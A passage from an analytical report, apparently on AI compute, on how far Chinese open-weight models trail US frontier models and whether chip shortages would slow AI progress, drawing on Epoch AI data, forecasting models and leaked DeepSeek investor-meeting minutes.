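| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
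| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Alibaba | April 2026 | – | 150.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | – | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | – | 158.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 equaled Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, although the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, used about as much compute for gpt-oss-120b as Alibaba did for Qwen3-235B, but its model scored five points lower. The error ranges overlap, and the gap may only reflect that OpenAI had little reason to give away its best work.

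DeepSeek's V4 supported Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release, April 24, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model in July that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. This was apparently the Kimi K3 discussed on an Interconnects podcast.

Developers of these models still say that chips matter, most fully in leaked minutes of an investor meeting held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. He said that the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could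 not afford to train one even with all of the roughly $7.4 billion it had just raised. Neither he nor the company has confirmed the minutes. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the minutes spread, which makes a forgery less likely. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was talking to investors, who are more likely to pay for chips if they think chips are the problem.

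According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. OpenAI had 85 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. Liang said larger Chinese companies needed the Ascend chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips."

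Using Chinese chips has delayed DeepSeek. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek tried that year to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's hardware but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, though inference went better. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. Training on these chips may be getting easier. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

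### How far behind these models are

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models. Measurements of open-weight models are therefore a fair guide to Chinese ones, though an imperfect one because Alibaba sells some Qwen models only as a service. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025.

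| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind US models, overall index | average since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Open behind closed, overall index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open behind closed, overall index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open behind closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Open behind closed, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek behind US companies, by its own reckoning | July 2026 | 12–18 months |

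The average since 2023 comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis, and the two newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newest figures each cover a single skill, so they don't prove that the overall lag has grown.

Four months probably understates the gap. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune a model for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the paper, private tests may exaggerate the gap because outside companies sometimes run open models badly.

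A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, yet scored 51 on an index where Claude Fable 5 scored 60. But these models' abilities extend beyond tests. Epoch AI used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

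### The case that scarcity forced better methods

DeepSeek's founder thinks necessity made his company efficient. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation that he has not confirmed, he says American companies don't have to cut costs and so "don't develop the capability." Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks this is partly right, because a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, while one with enormous runs tends to keep to methods it trusts. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers in direct response to a problem that the export controls created.

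But DeepSeek published these methods, so American companies can adopt them. If both sides become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Ho also sees no reason why companies with few chips should invent faster. The leading companies can run more experiments and pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Many of the most important inventions, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

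Liang says exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. But he also sees no ceiling to scaling, and he says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labeling data because the company cannot afford to buy as much data as its American rivals.

### The case that followers learn from the leaders

Followers can often reproduce a leader's advance quickly, even with little public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

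Developers short of chips can also distill, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. That is less than 1 percent of the text DeepSeek used for V3, but it takes only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's skill to another model. DeepSeek did this with several of Alibaba's Qwen models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9.

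Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other changes also helped.

Whether several-fold is enough depends on the lag. Suppose a follower trains with a tenth of the leaders' compute. If training compute at the frontier grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. A follower t months behind then needs methods that are

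10 / 13.5^(t/12)

times as efficient as the leaders' current ones. The last column repeats the calculation with methods that improve 10-fold a year.

| Lag | Advantage needed, methods improve 3× a year | Advantage needed, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.2× | 2.8× |
| 7 months | 2.2× | 1.1× |
| 12 months | 0.7× | 0.2× |

Followers four months behind need methods about three or four times as efficient as the leaders', which is roughly the advantage Ho thinks distillation alone can provide. Followers a year behind need no advantage. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the compute. If methods improve at the slower assumed rate, DeepSeek's would be 1.5 times as efficient as its rivals' with a 12-month lag, or 0.4 times as efficient with an 18-month lag.

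If a fourfold advantage came from better algorithms, the leading American companies could adopt them for a one-time gain of about six and a half months of progress at the recent pace. They would gain nothing if it came from distillation, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

Distillation can't be the full explanation, though. A new training run takes around three months, so a follower that began only when a leader released a model would have one month left to work out how that model was made. Chinese developers must already have had strong models of their own and been working on similar ideas. Ho adds that distillation cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

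### Evidence that could separate the two

The evidence so far suggests that developers short of chips follow advances made elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's analysis, American developers made every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025. The best evidence that a shortage forces developers to find more efficient methods would be a Chinese model that reached an important new ability first, with a tenth of the usual compute, because its developer could not have learned from an earlier model with that ability.

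Another test would come if American companies kept their best models to themselves. If the lag then grew quickly, that would mean followers had depended on distillation. The longer lag in cybersecurity might be an early sign of this dependence, since developers train public models to refuse some requests for help with hacking. But open models are just as far behind at assembling furniture, a skill no company has tried to withhold.

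DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), citing Bloomberg. In its projections for Horinger, Epoch AI counts each of these chips as about half an H100, so the cluster would have nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, around four times DeepSeek's stock in July. DeepSeek hopes to cut its lag to between three and six months. If it succeeds only after the new chips arrive, a lack of compute had probably been holding it back.

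The cleanest test of how much text written by other companies' models helps Chinese developers would be to train two models with the same Chinese training recipe and the same chips, one with that text and one without it. DeepSeek or Moonshot could do this at modest scale, but neither could remove all the text written by other companies' models, because chatbots wrote so much of the recent web.

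## How much AI progress would slow if chip growth slowed

If the growth of training compute fell from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, AI progress might slow by 40 percent, by 70 percent, or not at all, depending on what happened to software progress. Published forecasts differ mainly because they make different assumptions about this.

### Three cases

All the inputs below are assumptions. Before the slowdown, training compute grows 4-fold a year and methods become 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, that would be a severe slowdown, slightly worse than the 1.7-fold growth in new compute that EUV machines might allow around 2030.

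In the first case, researchers keep improving their methods 3-fold a year. In the second, software progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Compute growth falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, which on a log scale is log(1.5)/log(4) = 29 percent of its former rate, so the yearly software gain falls from 3-fold to 3^0.29, or about 1.4-fold. In the third, automated research doubles the pace of software progress, so the yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold.

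| Case | Training compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Pace compared with before | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 100% | 2.8 |
| Software unaffected | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 61% | 4.6 |
| Software slows in proportion | 1.5× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 29% | 9.5 |
| Automated research | 1.5× | 9× | 13.5× | 105% | 2.7 |

Automated research appears to make up for the shortage, but it would also help a developer with plenty of chips. If training compute still grew 4-fold a year, effective compute would grow 36-fold a year and reach a thousandfold gain in 1.9 years, about nine months sooner than with the shortage. Automation would also probably arrive gradually. If the pace of software progress doubled every two years rather than doubling immediately, a thousandfold gain under the shortage would take about three years.

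How much AI progress would slow depends less on how fast software was improving beforehand than on how much software progress depends on compute growth. If software kept improving 10-fold a year, AI progress would continue at 73 percent of its former pace, or at 53 percent if software kept improving 2-fold a year. If software progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, AI progress would fall to 29 percent of its former pace, whatever the starting rate.

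### Forecasts that tie software to compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume the proportional case. In their model, methods improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of methods, E is experimental compute, β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the same rate on a log scale. Halving the growth of both experimental and training compute therefore halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. At the rates in the table, a task length that had doubled every seven months would double only every two years.

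They applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

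The projected dates already look too late, because task length has recently doubled every 131 days, but the projected delays are still informative. The delays could be longer if each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, as the data weakly suggest. Week-long tasks would then arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model reduces the slowdown only slightly, with halved compute growth slowing the growth in task length by about 45 percent instead of 50.

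The evidence for proportionality is weak, because compute and task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and any two steady trends look proportional. The conclusion that task length would grow more slowly if compute did comes from the equation, which gives labor no role and so rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. METR expected a milder effect in its original paper on task length, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because developers would partly make up for limited compute by investing more in algorithms.

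### Forecasts that include automated research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, also includes a slowdown in compute growth. In its model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and annual growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The median simulation still reaches 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software at least 1,000 times as efficient as today's.

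Kwa's model multiplies labor and compute, each raised to a power, so more of either raises research output even if the other stays fixed. With exponents near the middle of his ranges, automating 99 percent of research work raises output only about 2.6-fold, while ten times the compute raises it about 5-fold. He found that changing the balance between labor and compute had little effect on the predicted date, because both grow quickly. The balance would matter more in an early shortage, since he assumes that compute grows 18-fold between the start of 2026 and the start of 2029. Kwa thinks superhuman AI researchers would be delayed past 2036 only if progress "hit a wall", meaning that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a new architecture, and laboratories run out of new ways to turn spending into performance.

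The group behind the scenario *AI 2027* has a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In it, software progress depends on coding labor, experimental compute and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). The median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers is the end of 2031, about five years later than in the group's earlier model. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the difference, and counting experimental compute as an input accounts for about one more.

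The model can also simulate progress without more chips, after AI has taken over all research and when better research taste is the only source of improvement. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last, but in 38 percent of simulations the doublings get faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose many of the inputs by judgment, so these percentages mostly reflect their uncertainty.

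Their dates have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is 2-fold now and would be 20-fold with an Automated Coder, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which again gives mid-2028.

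That short calculation leaves out compute, so it cannot show the effect of a chip shortage. The full model includes compute, and its August version also simulates the training run a developer needs before it can use a new method. This addition made very fast progress less likely in the model. The forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, without government restrictions.

### GATE's $25 trillion

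*GATE* treats chip supply largely as something the world can buy. Its planner divides the whole economy's spending among chips, research and everything else to maximize the value of consumption over time. Spending on research improves software, with diminishing returns, and AI that can do more work makes further investment worthwhile. In the standard version, the planner knows the returns in advance.

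In 2025, the best policy according to Epoch AI's GATE model was to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI itself called dubious. That is about 25 times the capital spending Epoch AI expected for 2026, and nearly a quarter of what the world economy produces in a year. An optional setting adds uncertainty about returns, which leads to more moderate investment. With median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive, but it doesn't explicitly include the years needed to build a chip factory, so it is a poor guide to a chip shortage unless the user imposes one.

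### How Cotra's 2020 forecast went wrong

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Her "biological anchors" report put the median date for such AI at around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas later figures from Epoch AI imply 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to almost 700-fold.

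Software accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured on a log scale. Cotra expected methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimates 200 percent, or 3-fold. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, where the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress because researchers cannot directly optimize for an AI that nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, her rate would have been only 68 percent a year. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model.

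The writer John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, and its median date moved to 2030. This is a good reason not to forecast AI from chip supply alone. But compute grew rapidly throughout those six years, so the episode doesn't show how much of the unexpected software progress would have happened during a shortage.

### Epoch AI's 2024 limits, checked in late 2026

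Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power was likely to be the first limit on this growth and chips the second.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) | Situation in late 2026 |
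|---|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Growing much faster than expected |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | The tightest limit, especially memory |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Enough so far, but perhaps not in 2028 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Still far off |

The study's power forecast was too low. It projected that US data center capacity would grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, but companies are adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone, according to SemiAnalysis. The study correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main constraints on chips. Its central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run remains plausible, since the world will have nearly 900 million by the end of 2029 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

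Data may become a problem sooner than the study suggested. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, one writer's set of estimates, projects that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would need 4.5 times as much data as will be available. Each training step also takes some minimum time, and many steps must happen in order, so latency eventually stops extra chips from speeding up training. The lowest estimate puts that limit at about 3,000 times the size of the largest run so far.

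That run is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data gives Epoch AI's estimate as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 14 times the estimate for GPT-5, so OpenAI has resumed larger runs. If training compute had grown 4-fold a year from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the study's starting point, it would have reached about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then. The largest runs now need to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

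However, Grok 4 had already used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so the record for training compute grew only about 1.7-fold a year over the next 14 months, close to the slowdown in the three cases. Capabilities kept improving. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its capabilities index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training.

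This favors better methods, but less strongly than it first appears. About half of notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more compute. Companies were also not short of compute in total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

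### Why a slowdown would show late

Chips that have been sold but not yet switched on act as a stockpile. At the end of 2025, this stockpile was large enough to raise the world's running compute by 25 to 67 percent without further sales.

Developers can also give final training runs a larger share of their chips. Suppose a company uses half its compute for research and a tenth of that half for final runs, so final runs take 5 percent of the total. If total compute grows only 1.5-fold a year but compute for final runs grows 4-fold, the share used for final runs must rise to 13 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 95 percent after three. The company could therefore sustain that growth in final runs for about two years despite a shortage, leaving less compute for experiments and customers. Epoch AI similarly estimated in 2025 that training compute could keep growing 5-fold a year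 for one or two years after total compute growth slowed.

More efficient inference would soften the effect on customers. Capacity for running AI agents has been growing faster than arithmetic capacity, so a developer could serve more people and still move some chips to research. The effect would also be delayed. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software progress takes months to adjust to slower compute growth, and a developer then needs more time to train and release a model.

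Growth in training compute could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer, which has little to do with chips. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Developers should reach that length around 2027. If they did nothing to compensate, training compute would then grow 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

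### Indicators to watch

The first question is whether a shortage has begun. The amount of new compute sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and growth below 2-fold for a full year would be a clear slowdown. Performance per dollar is improving 49 percent a year. If it stopped improving while new chips kept getting better, scarcity would be raising prices, and Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper would be failing.

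The size of the largest data center gives an earlier warning of a slowdown. The current largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it should pass 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so the trend will break unless another site grows faster. Cloud companies that spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in may also cut orders before factories run out of capacity.

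If compute growth falls to about 1.5-fold a year, the following measures would help distinguish the two views. The values for the capabilities index and task length come from the three cases and assume that both keep their past relationship with effective compute. The other thresholds are rough judgments.

| Indicator | Latest value | Would favor chips setting the pace | Would favor better methods |
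|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index | 14 points a year | About 4 points | 8 points or more |
| Doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete | 4.3 months | About 15 months | 7 months or less |
| Training compute of record-setting models | Up to 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Every new record needs several times more | New records at 10²⁶ FLOP or less |
| Speed-up in coding from AI | About 2-fold | Above 10-fold, but software progress stays at 3-fold a year or less | Above 10-fold, and software progress rises toward 8-fold a year |

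On Kokotajlo's trend, the coding speed-up should pass 10-fold around the end of 2027. If it does and models improve no faster than before, the most likely explanation is a shortage of experiments, because developers would have far more programming labor. The capabilities index and task length probably won't be good evidence until two years after compute growth falls, since developers could spend that time moving chips from experiments and customers into final training.
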